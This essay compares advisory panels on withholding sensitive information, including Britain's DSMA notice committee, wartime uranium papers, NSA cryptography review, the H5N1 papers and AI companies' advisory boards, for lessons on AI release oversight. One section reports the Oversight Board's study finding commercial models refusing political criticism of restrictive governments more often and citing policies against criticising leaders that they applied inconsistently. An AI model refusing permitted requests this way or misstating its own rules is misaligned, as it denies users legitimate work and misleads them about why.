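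Wilson's government replaced Lohan with Vice-Admiral Sir Norman Denning, but the damage lasted for some time. That autumn newspapers were publishing details about Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union. The committee sent out new notices, milder than the old ones, which its press members had judged reasonable. McLachlan (1967) reported in *The Navy's back* that editors ignored them anyway. The press members could not make their colleagues follow the notices they had agreed to.

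### The committee today

In 1971 the committee cancelled all the existing notices and replaced them with standing ones, which identify sensitive subjects for editors in advance. It first made the notices public in 1993, according to The National Archives' *Services, Press and Broadcasting Committee and predecessors*. Until then readers could not know what the committee had asked their newspapers to leave out.

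The DSMA Committee's *Standing notices* summarises the five current notices. They cover military operations and capabilities, weapons, special forces and intelligence agencies, sensitive sites, and people in sensitive jobs and their families. An editor with a story in one of these areas can publish it, drop it or ask the secretary for advice. The secretary can also issue a supplementary notice about a particular event. He did so in 2024 over a possible evacuation of British citizens from Lebanon, and issued no others in the following eighteen months.

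The DSMA Committee's chair is Paul Wyatt, an official who directs security policy at the Ministry of Defence. The vice-chair, John Battle of the television news company ITN, leads the media side. The committee lists five other officials, from the Cabinet Office, the Foreign Office, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, and nineteen other media members. The News Media Association, a newspaper trade body, nominates seven of the nineteen. The BBC, ITV and Sky nominate one each, and six come from other trade bodies and news companies. The chair and vice-chair jointly nominate the last three: a freelance journalist, the editor of the technology site The Register and a director of BFBS, the armed forces' broadcaster.

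All the committee's members have a stake in its decisions. None represents readers, and the committee includes no academic or civil liberties group that could say when the editors and officials are both wrong.

The government pays the committee's costs. The secretary, Geoffrey Dodds, is a retired army brigadier, and his two deputies are retired naval officers. According to the DSMA Committee's *What qualifications are required in selecting the Secretary?*, the post calls for someone with no past or present conflict of interest in the subjects of the notices. A career in the army helps a secretary get answers from the Ministry of Defence, but it might also seem to be such a conflict.

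An independent review in 2015 recommended an independent chair. The government refused because this might have turned an advisory committee into an arbitration body, according to the DSMA Committee's *What were the recommendations of the DPBAC and DA-Notice Review?* In other words, the government feared that the committee would take over decisions it was only meant to advise on. To prevent this, the government kept one of its own officials in the chair, which makes it easier for the government to capture the panel.

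### From a journalist's query to an editor's decision

In June 2025 activists from Palestine Action attacked the RAF Brize Norton air base. Investigative journalists then photographed the perimeters of RAF airfields. Their pictures, together with Google Earth images, showed many places where an intruder could get in. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025) describe how the secretary handled the story.

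Dodds thought publication could help anyone planning a similar attack and endanger families who lived inside the fence. He advised the journalists not to show or give the locations of flimsy stretches of fence or places with only vegetation. The editor ran the article but withheld the airfields' names and locations and the parts of the images that showed vulnerable sections. Readers could still learn that some bases were badly protected, but not which ones.

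The committee itself had no part in this advice. It meets twice a year, and a story that is ready to run can't wait that long. The committee sets the policy and questions the secretary afterwards. Dodds told Allison in *How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom* that he might get "a pat on the back or a slapped wrist". A panel on AI releases would probably also need an officer who can give advice between meetings, because a developer may discover a dangerous ability only days before a launch.

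Dodds does not advise against publishing what is already widely available. Under the DSMA Committee's *Terms & Conditions*, he considers whether major news organisations have run the information and how prominent it is in search engines. Information that takes great effort to find may still deserve protection. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The committee's test is useful for assessing that argument because it distinguishes what most people can find easily from what is merely possible to find.

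A department can also make advice impossible by refusing to explain its objection. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) record that one department objected to footage of decontamination techniques in a nearly finished documentary on the 2018 Salisbury poisonings. The department considered the matter too sensitive to explain to Dodds, so he could tell the producers nothing. The footage turned out to have been on the internet for more than eight years, and Channel 4 broadcast the film. The department had repeated the Foreign Office's mistake of 1967, though with milder consequences.

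### What the figures and minutes leave out

The DSMA Committee counted 59 requests for advice from April to October 2025 (DSMA Committee, 2025) and 52 in the next six months (DSMA Committee, 2026). Together with the two previous summaries (DSMA Committee, 2024; DSMA Committee, 2025), the figures cover two years.

| Period | From the media | From officials | From the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
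| April–October 2024 | 24 | 22 | 8 | 54 |
| October 2024–April 2025 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 40 |
| April–October 2025 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 59 |
| October 2025–April 2026 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 52 |

The media made only 82 of these 205 requests, or less than one a week. Price's office could receive more than 82 in two days, but it operated during a world war, and in Britain a standing notice may answer many questions without a call. Officials asked for advice almost as often as journalists did, so the totals are a poor measure of how much editors hold back.

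The subjects of the requests have also changed. In the latest period, 14 of the 52 requests were about the notice system itself, twice as many as in the period before. Requests about special forces fell from 16 to 6. Dodds told the committee that fewer requests now raised substantive issues. The media members were surprised that there had not been more requests.

The published minutes are informative for a body that deals in secrets. They list everyone who attended and describe several cases, but they don't identify the journalists or news organisations involved in them, and they don't always record what an editor did. In one case, a journalist had found that military personnel at sensitive bases were posting their running routes on the app Strava. Dodds advised him to leave out anything that could help someone get into the sites, physically or electronically. The minutes don't record whether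 he followed the advice.

The committee also recorded in April 2026 that someone had complained about the system and about a briefing to a third party. The chair and vice-chair had "taken appropriate action", but the minutes give no details of the complaint or the action. Officials' briefings on military operations usually go unrecorded. Dodds chose his cases to show the system working well, so they may under-represent its failures, although he did report the Salisbury failure.

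### Editors and companies that refused

In January 2017 a notice asked British editors not to name Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer who had compiled a dossier alleging collusion between Donald Trump's presidential campaign and Russia. The BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Daily Telegraph* were among the outlets that named him anyway. According to Dodds, the news organisations that published Edward Snowden's leaks about American and British surveillance in 2013 did not consult the committee until about two weeks afterwards. Dodds cannot penalise editors for any of this, and he told Allison that journalists would stop talking to him if he could.

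Technology companies are harder to bring in. Dodds had talked to several social media companies, which seemed to understand the system, but the idea never reached a more senior level. Politico reported in February 2024 that the big American companies had refused to take part, and that the committee had discussed using the media regulator, Ofcom, and the Online Safety Act to put pressure on them. That would mean giving up the voluntary principle for the companies while keeping it for newspapers.

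The system stops working once information is published abroad. If an American outlet names a member of the special forces, Dodds can no longer advise a British one to withhold the name. A British or American panel on AI would have the same problem if a Chinese developer published its model's weights, and the weights would do more damage than a name.

Australia's committee faded away without any such defeat. It began in 1952 and agreed eight notices at its first meeting, on subjects such as atomic tests and troop movements in the Korean War. By 1982, when it last met, there were four, including one on the whereabouts of two Soviet defectors, Vladimir Petrov and Evdokia Petrova. Nobody abolished the notices, but the 1995 Commission of Inquiry into the Australian Secret Intelligence Service reported that newspapers, reminded of the system in 1993 and 1994, admitted they had not known it still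 existed. Voluntary restraint needs somebody to keep asking for it. Britain's system seems to need the talks that its secretary still gives to journalism students and government departments.

### Cosy self-censorship?

The committee looks too comfortable. Editors meet officials inside the Ministry of Defence, hear confidential briefings and then go down to Henry VIII's wine cellar for an informal gathering. The committee also has an annual dinner at the RAF Club. Editors who enjoy this access may not want to lose it, and readers never see the stories they withhold.

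The DSMA Committee's *About the system* defends the arrangement as a set of voluntary guidelines and admits that it is imperfect, since some small organisations have never followed it. The strongest evidence that the guidelines are voluntary is that editors sometimes refuse the committee's advice. Editors also print a good deal after taking advice. In 2026 Dodds had no objection when a defence editor wanted to report a build-up of American aircraft at RAF Fairford, and advised only against speculation about British special forces in Venezuela.

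The media members are also willing to challenge the government. In November 2025 they objected to a bill that would presume anonymity for police firearms officers charged after a shooting, and complained that the home secretary had not answered them. Home Office officials and ministers talked to media bodies over the following months, but the bill became law with the presumption in it. The journalists had access to the government and could speak bluntly to it, but they got little of what they wanted.

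So editors do have a choice, but they don't always have enough information to judge the danger. They have to rely on Dodds, who relies on departments that may exaggerate a danger or refuse to explain it. In 2025 a journalist wrote about how the intelligence agencies had gathered evidence against two British men accused of spying for China. Their prosecution had failed, and there was great public interest in why. Dodds advised against publishing any of the agencies' methods. The journalist submitted another draft, received more comments and gave up the article. Nobody outside the exchange can tell whether it contained real secrets or showed the agencies in a bad light.

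The government does not rely on voluntary restraint when it thinks the stakes are high enough. After officials accidentally released the personal details of many Afghans who had sought help from Britain, a journalist asked the secretary for advice, took it and did not publish. The government went to court anyway, and the judge granted a super-injunction, which forbids any mention of the order itself. Unlike the advice, the order could bind everyone else who might learn of the leak. The acting chair told the committee that many lives had been at risk and that most of those in danger had moved to safety while the order was in force.

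## What happened when panels advised on withholding scientific research?

American scientists had to decide whether to withhold research on uranium in 1940, cryptography around 1980 and influenza in 2011. Each time, a panel gave advice but could not forbid publication. A scientist who withholds a paper gives up credit for a discovery, at least for a time. That is closer to what an AI developer gives up by holding back a model than what a newspaper editor gives up by dropping a story, usually to protect somebody else's secret.

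| | Uranium, from 1940 | Cryptography, 1980–81 | Influenza, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six scientists, one of them head of a federal agency | Nine academics, administrators and a lawyer for the National Security Agency | A federal board of outside experts, 18 of whom voted in March 2012 |
| Question | Should a journal print this paper? | How can the agency review papers without unduly hampering research? | Should two papers appear, and how much of them? |
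| Advice | Print some, withhold others | Voluntary review, on trial | First remove details, then publish |
| Who decided | Authors and editors | Authors and publishers | The journals, after hearing from the government |
| Result | Near-silence until after the war | About 46 papers reviewed by 1982 | Both papers published in 2012 |

### The uranium papers

Physicists began withholding uranium research years before Byron Price's office asked newspapers to avoid the subject, but their first attempt failed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and that Germany would use it to build a bomb. In March 1939, his circle proposed that authors keep sending papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in friendly countries would exchange the manuscripts privately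 (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*).

Leading British physicists agreed. Enrico Fermi of Columbia University agreed reluctantly, because he thought publication was basic to scientific morality. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already published one of their results. Weart thinks the team might have taken the idea more seriously from Fermi or another leading scientist than from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The Paris team's next paper appeared on 22 April 1939 and helped start official nuclear research in Britain and Germany.

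Szilard then turned to the American government. In April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary. Szilard was already persuading colleagues one at a time. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a nuclear reactor, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him too. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on a much rarer material, which they could never get enough of. This is the clearest evidence in Weart's account that secrecy mattered, and no committee was involved in Fermi's decision.

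Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these private favours into a system. In the spring of 1940 he proposed a censorship committee to the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, chaired the main committee, which covered every field of military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an early history of the bomb project, lists the subcommittee's other members as Jesse Beams, Lyman Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner. Briggs directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's uranium committee, so Weart slightly overstates the case when he writes that the government took no part.

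Breit recalled in an AIP interview, *Gregory Breit* (1975), that he had described the subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He trusted his correspondents without waiting for official clearance. He left out Szilard, who had argued for secrecy longer than anyone, because there was some prejudice against him.

Journal editors sent Breit any paper they had doubts about. He usually mailed copies to the subcommittee's members, collected their views and told the editor the outcome. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers for publication and sent sensitive ones only to a few people who needed them. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating with the main committee, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World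 War II*.

In June 1940 scientists accepted what many of them had rejected in 1939, mainly because of the war. German troops were overrunning France when Breit wrote to the editors. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading laboratory at Berkeley, told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. A recent mistake had also alarmed scientists. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a paper by Berkeley physicists on the first step towards making plutonium. They had not seen its connection with a bomb, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

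Formally, each editor still decided what to print. But Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation", and editors seem to have usually followed the subcommittee's advice. The subcommittee came close to taking over the decision, with the editors' consent. Its work soon dwindled because most physicists joined military projects and stopped submitting papers.

### Getting the credit, and ending the secrecy

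The best-known papers withheld in these years reported the discovery of plutonium. The *Physical Review* received them from Berkeley in early 1941 and printed them in April 1946. *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) quotes the footnote that explained the delay and referred readers to the original date of receipt. The delay did no obvious harm to the careers of two of the discoverers, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

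Anthropic's hashes for unpatched software flaws serve the same purpose as those dates, but they can't make up for lost sales. Szilard had seen a similar problem among physicists, and he suggested extra pay for young researchers who gave up publications before they had made their names.

Nobody had arranged in advance how the secrecy would end. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces letters in which John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, tried to settle the question. In March 1946 he offered Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, the chance to stop the publication of 18 papers. Condon took three weeks to reply. He thought further delay would only harm research, but he was nervous about a "spy scare" and referred Tate to Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as chairman of the bomb project's declassification committee.

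Tolman answered that authors and editors had no legal duty to consult anyone, although a prudent editor would ask the official then in charge of declassification. Tate had already warned that it was probably too late to stop some of the papers. It is unclear whether Tate made the call. Many of the papers came out that month, eight months after Japan surrendered. None of the letters that APS News quotes mentions Breit's committee.

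Ball doubts that the secrecy achieved much, because plutonium was an obvious next step from published work and Soviet scientists guessed why American papers on fission had stopped. The carbon measurement is a good counterexample to his first point, since German scientists got it wrong. But his second point is a problem for any panel that withholds a whole subject. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing on one topic would give rivals the same clue.

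### The cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful new encryption methods, which could help foreign governments hide their messages or notice weaknesses in their existing codes. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the quarrel that followed.

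In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law, giving only his home address. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also describes the warning as unofficial. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure that the universities would provide support in court.

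In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. After protests, the office withdrew the order that June.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with money from the National Science Foundation. The group had nine members, including Davida. Professional societies nominated the mathematicians and computer scientists, and the other members were university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group's task was to satisfy the agency's concerns without unduly hampering research or infringing free speech.

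That wording presupposed that the agency's concerns should be satisfied. The members at first did not want to be bound by this premise, but they eventually accepted, as a working hypothesis, that some restraint was needed. They could not test the hypothesis because they had neither sought nor received security clearance. But they rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

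Under the recommended plan, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five. The director of the NSA would appoint two members and the president's science adviser the other three. Authors and publishers could ignore the panel's conclusion or refuse to take part at all.

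The appeal panel offered weaker protection than it appeared to, because executive branch officials would choose all five members, with no say for authors or journals. Its best feature was that it gave the NSA a reason to explain its objections, since an unexplained one would be hard to defend before the three members the agency had not chosen.

Davida, who had himself received a secrecy order, was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

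Many researchers took part. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the procedure, a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency thought two of them had implications for national security. Everyone was satisfied with the solution in both cases, and apparently neither required the appeal panel. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already sending the agency all its cryptography papers at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment. Wallerstein gives no figure for authors who bypassed the review.

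The government had not made review compulsory by then, so Davida's main fear had not come true. But it could influence researchers through their grants. Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had asked the National Science Foundation to fund their work, and in 1980 the NSA objected that publishing it could damage national security. The foundation funded Adleman on condition that he gave it up to sixty days to review any results that might need to be classified. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the same terms and negotiated different ones. A researcher who wanted another grant might not have felt entirely free to refuse a voluntary review.

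The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried about the precedent, and that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through while the agency and a journal were both reviewing it. That possibility has been easier to imagine since 2026, when a panel of cryptographers had to assess results that an AI model had found.

Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the NSA used codes itself and could judge a paper quickly. Frontier AI is a similarly small field, but no official body has comparable expertise in it. The parallel timetable would be easier to copy. An outside review that ran alongside a developer's final tests might add little or no delay.

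### Two influenza papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that is highly dangerous to people but was not known to spread through the air between mammals. In 2011 two teams altered it so that it could spread this way between ferrets, which scientists use to study human influenza. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded both studies.

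The government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts in fields such as infectious disease, public health and national security, with staff provided by NIH. The board thought the studies were valuable because they showed that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat. But it feared that someone could use the details to make the virus, and in December it recommended publishing the papers without those details. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that NIH agreed and both journals held off on publishing, although the advice was not binding.

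Under the December plan, selected scientists would still receive the full papers, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. But there was no secure system for sharing them, and officials came to think that nobody could build one quickly, if at all. That left the board to choose between publishing the work and suppressing it. An AI developer has a middle option, which is to gate access to a model. The developer can also withdraw that access later, whereas nobody can take back a paper that a scientist has already read.

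Participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the two studies in full. The researchers presented unpublished data there and explained points that readers had misunderstood, then revised their papers. MDedge reported in a headline that the board's later reversal brought it into line with the WHO.

The Department of Health and Human Services called the board back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. Its members read the revised papers, questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature and heard a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had clarified some scientific points.

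The majority did not think Fouchier's altered viruses were both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought the viruses were as dangerous as the original strain, and so publication would help somebody misuse the research in the near term. The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of publication. The majority expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous mutations. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance was too poor to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

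So the board disagreed about facts as well as about how much risk to accept, though philosophers dispute how far the two can be separated. The majority also argued that countries with H5N1 outbreaks might think the United States was hiding information they needed, and stop cooperating with it. Virologists have no special expertise in diplomacy, but this was a legitimate concern for a panel advising a government.

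The board sent its advice to the NIH director and the health secretary, who were to consult the rest of the government (NSABB, 2012). *Nature*'s editor said he was "delighted" by the board's vote, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The government accepted the recommendation, and the NIH director, Francis Collins, described the board's reasoning in a statement NIH published in April. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper at the beginning of May, and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

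### Did officials arrange the answer?

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. He then wrote a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported, and somebody leaked it. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter. Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News, which disclosed the connection.

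He wrote that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The experts who spoke on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the board's advice would affect them. Nobody from front-line surveillance spoke about whether the data would be useful there. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, because it ignored the danger of careless researchers repeating the experiments in unsafe laboratories. He did not allege a sinister motive, but he thought officials wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a careful comparison of risks and benefits.

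Patterson replied on 25 April, and CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her answers. She wrote that the board had considered revised papers and was not simply reconsidering its old advice. She said NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March, eight days before the meeting, and had no record of Osterholm commenting or suggesting experts. She added that an agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough. She also wrote that there was "no 'right answer'" that NIH wanted (quoted in 660 CityNews, 2012).

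Patterson had good answers on procedure but was less convincing on the interests of the people who briefed the board. She pointed out that the board's members were impartial experts, but this does not make the speakers disinterested. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought Osterholm's points were valid and deserved serious discussion.

The votes suggest that the agenda was not decisive. The same 18 members heard the same speakers on both papers, yet they were unanimous on one and split on the other. Osterholm himself distinguished between the two papers. The members were evidently responding to what was in them. Still, the vote on Fouchier's paper would have been tied if only three of the twelve members in the majority had changed sides, and more sceptical speakers might have persuaded three people.

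In December, NIH had also accepted the advice to remove details, so it probably hadn't been determined to publish everything from the start. But it had paid for the research and organised the meeting to judge it. An agency in that position will attract suspicion however well it behaves. An AI company that chose the experts to brief its own panel would attract the same suspicion, which it could reduce by letting the panel invite some of them.

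### What changed the advice

New members don't seem to explain any of the three outcomes. Many of the physicists who withheld papers in 1940 had taken part in the failed attempt of 1939, and there is no sign that newcomers changed the biosecurity board's vote.

The physicists changed course mainly because of the war, although the committee also gave editors a respected person to consult. For the cryptographers, the wording of the question mattered most. If the study group had been free to ask whether the NSA needed to see papers at all, it might have recommended nothing, or asked for security clearance to find out. The agency's pressure shaped that wording, since researchers had already seen a threatening letter and secrecy orders.

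The influenza case is harder to explain because several things changed between December and March. The papers had been revised, the board had more data, redaction had become impractical, and participants at the WHO meeting had favoured full publication. Kawaoka attributed the board's reversal to a better understanding of what his work meant for public health. This is plausible for his own paper, on which nobody dissented, but it does not explain the twelve votes in favour of Fouchier's.

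A panel on AI would often face the same problem. A developer can add safeguards to a model and ask again, much as Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and by then its competitors may have released something similar. If the panel changes its advice, outsiders will want to know whether it did so because the model was safer or because the developer was impatient to release it. The biosecurity board's report at least helps outsiders judge why the board changed its advice, because it lists the new evidence and gives both the majority's and the minority's reasons.

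### The biosecurity board in 2026

The biosecurity board has survived, at least on paper. The health department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025, including 49 at NIH, by the count in Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, but this board was not among them. A federal statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §283r*, gives it some protection by requiring the health secretary to maintain it. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* still describes a board of up to 25 voting members that takes up questions at the government's request, but the statute cannot ensure that the government asks it about anything important.

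Under a new policy in 2026, the government moved review of the most dangerous biological research to a new Independent Third-Party Review Board. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports in its *Washington Update* that the board will serve every federal agency. The policy replaced the earlier federal rules, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Researchers and their institutions must also declare that proposed work does not fall under the policy's definition of dangerous research.

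The new policy requires agencies to identify the riskiest work before they fund it. The old board had asked for something like this in 2012, when it said that such risks should be dealt with early in the research, not when a manuscript was ready to print. By the time the board saw the influenza papers, the altered viruses already existed, and Fouchier told the March meeting that he had found another mutation not in his paper. An AI panel that first hears of a model shortly before launch would be in much the same position, because the developer would already have the finished model and perhaps a stronger one in training.

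## What have AI companies' outside panels been asked, and did the companies follow them?

In 2012 the National Institutes of Health organised a panel's review of research it had funded. An AI company with an advisory panel is usually even more closely involved, since it chooses the members, decides what to ask them and sells the product. Most of these panels have advised on ethics in general. Companies have seldom asked one whether to release a particular product, but in a few cases both the advice and the company's response are known.

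### Two early boards, at Google and Axon

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It had published AI principles the year before, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme. It wanted outsiders to discuss hard questions that the principles raised, such as facial recognition. Google chose the eight members, who included a mathematician, a philosopher, a former American diplomat and the head of a drone company. It planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

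The council never met. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The members had seen no product and given no advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have followed it. Google could have replaced James or defended her, but closing the council was easier, and nothing in the arrangement prevented it.

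Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and chose experts in computing, law, policing and civil liberties to serve on it. In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was too unreliable to justify its use there. Axon agreed, and the board published its report.

Axon later asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022, after long discussion, the board voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced a plan that went far beyond the trial the board had just rejected. He said the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings and suggested placing them in schools.

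Nine members resigned. In a joint statement they disclosed the vote and wrote that they had pleaded with the company to pull back before the announcement. Smith had gone ahead despite the private vote, but he paused the project within days of announcing it, when the dispute became public. The resignations were probably not the only reason, since many other people had attacked the plan. Arthur Hays Sulzberger had similar influence over the American navy in 1942, when he threatened to abandon the press code. But board members can resign only once, and Axon later appointed a different advisory council.

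### Meta's board: binding on posts, advisory on policy

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board more power than Google or Axon gave their panels. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the board in 2018, arguing that Meta should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own. Meta picked the first co-chairs, and then chose the other early members with them. It funds the board through a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting off funding, although Meta has since had to add more money.

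The board's rulings on individual posts are binding. If it decides that Meta was wrong to remove a post, Meta must restore it unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are only advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

The board used both powers when it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook. The company had suspended him indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and referred the case to the board. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that an indefinite penalty was improper, and gave Facebook six months to set a proportionate one. Facebook chose two years. The board also made 19 policy recommendations, and the company promised to carry out 15 in full. Anthropic's pause on new releases also has no end date, but no outside body can require Anthropic to set one.

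Meta's Oversight Board relies on the company for much of what it knows. In the 2021 Trump case, it asked about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them. Newspaper reports later that year showed that the system was far larger than the company had implied, and the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming. Meta then asked the board for advice on cross-check. Meta must respond to the board's recommendations, but it does not have to consult the board before changing its policies. In January 2025, it announced that it was ending its American fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the changes as hasty in April.

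### The board tests language models

The Oversight Board turned to AI in July 2026 with *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, which examined ten commercial language models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The board, which then had 20 members, had heard cases about government pressure on social media and wanted to know whether models had absorbed the same restrictions.

The study asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. It used ordinary commercial interfaces and an Australian internet address, so that local censorship law could not explain the results. It sorted the countries by rating from Freedom House, an organisation that measures political freedom. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit free speech and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it.

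When asked for a flyer for protests against the king of Thailand, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to produce anything that broke the Thai law against insulting the monarch. Some models claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders when the subject was Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but wrote the flyer when it was Donald Trump or King Charles. The board also asked the models for opinions. They did not refuse these requests significantly more often for restrictive governments, but when they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting against those governments, often because of the danger to the protester. This advice may be sensible for someone in Riyadh but makes less sense for a user in Sydney.

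Refusals of this kind are release restrictions that users cannot easily notice. The board could find them without any company's permission or help, which is an advantage over a panel that sees only what the developer chooses to show it. But the board could not see inside the companies, so it could not tell whether the refusals came from deliberate rules, training data or something else. It also used few prompts, and at least one of the models it tested, Claude Opus 4, was more than a year old.

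The board advised AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' output, explain how they responded, and tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure had led to a refusal. This advice was for the industry in general and did not address a particular release. Four of the five companies had never agreed to respond to the board, and it is unclear whether Meta's duty to respond covers this kind of report. It is also unclear whether any of the five changed a model because of the report.

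### Would the same arrangement suit AI releases?

Several of the board's members want AI companies to accept some kind of independent oversight. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on her experience as a member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a limit that it accepts in advance and cannot drop when a competitor launches something better, and advice alone cannot impose such a limit.

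Two of her colleagues, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, made a more specific proposal in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*. They want independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish reasoned opinions on whether a company has kept to its stated values. They also repeat Nossel's criticism that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models is unenforceable and recognises no rights for users.

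They are hardly neutral about boards like their own, but publishing reasons is a good idea. Meta's board has shown that a company can tolerate public criticism from a body it pays for. The idea suits some AI decisions better than others, however. Meta's board usually rules after the event, on posts that Meta can restore or remove. A similar body could hear a complaint that a model wrongly refuses to criticise the king of Thailand, and the developer could then change the filter. A ruling would be of little use if it came months after a developer had published a dangerous model's weights.

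### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The announcement followed public anger over the first known case of a minor's suicide linked to ChatGPT, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch*. OpenAI chose the eight members, who study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it had already consulted many of them informally, for example while developing parental controls. The council's job was to give advice, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI.

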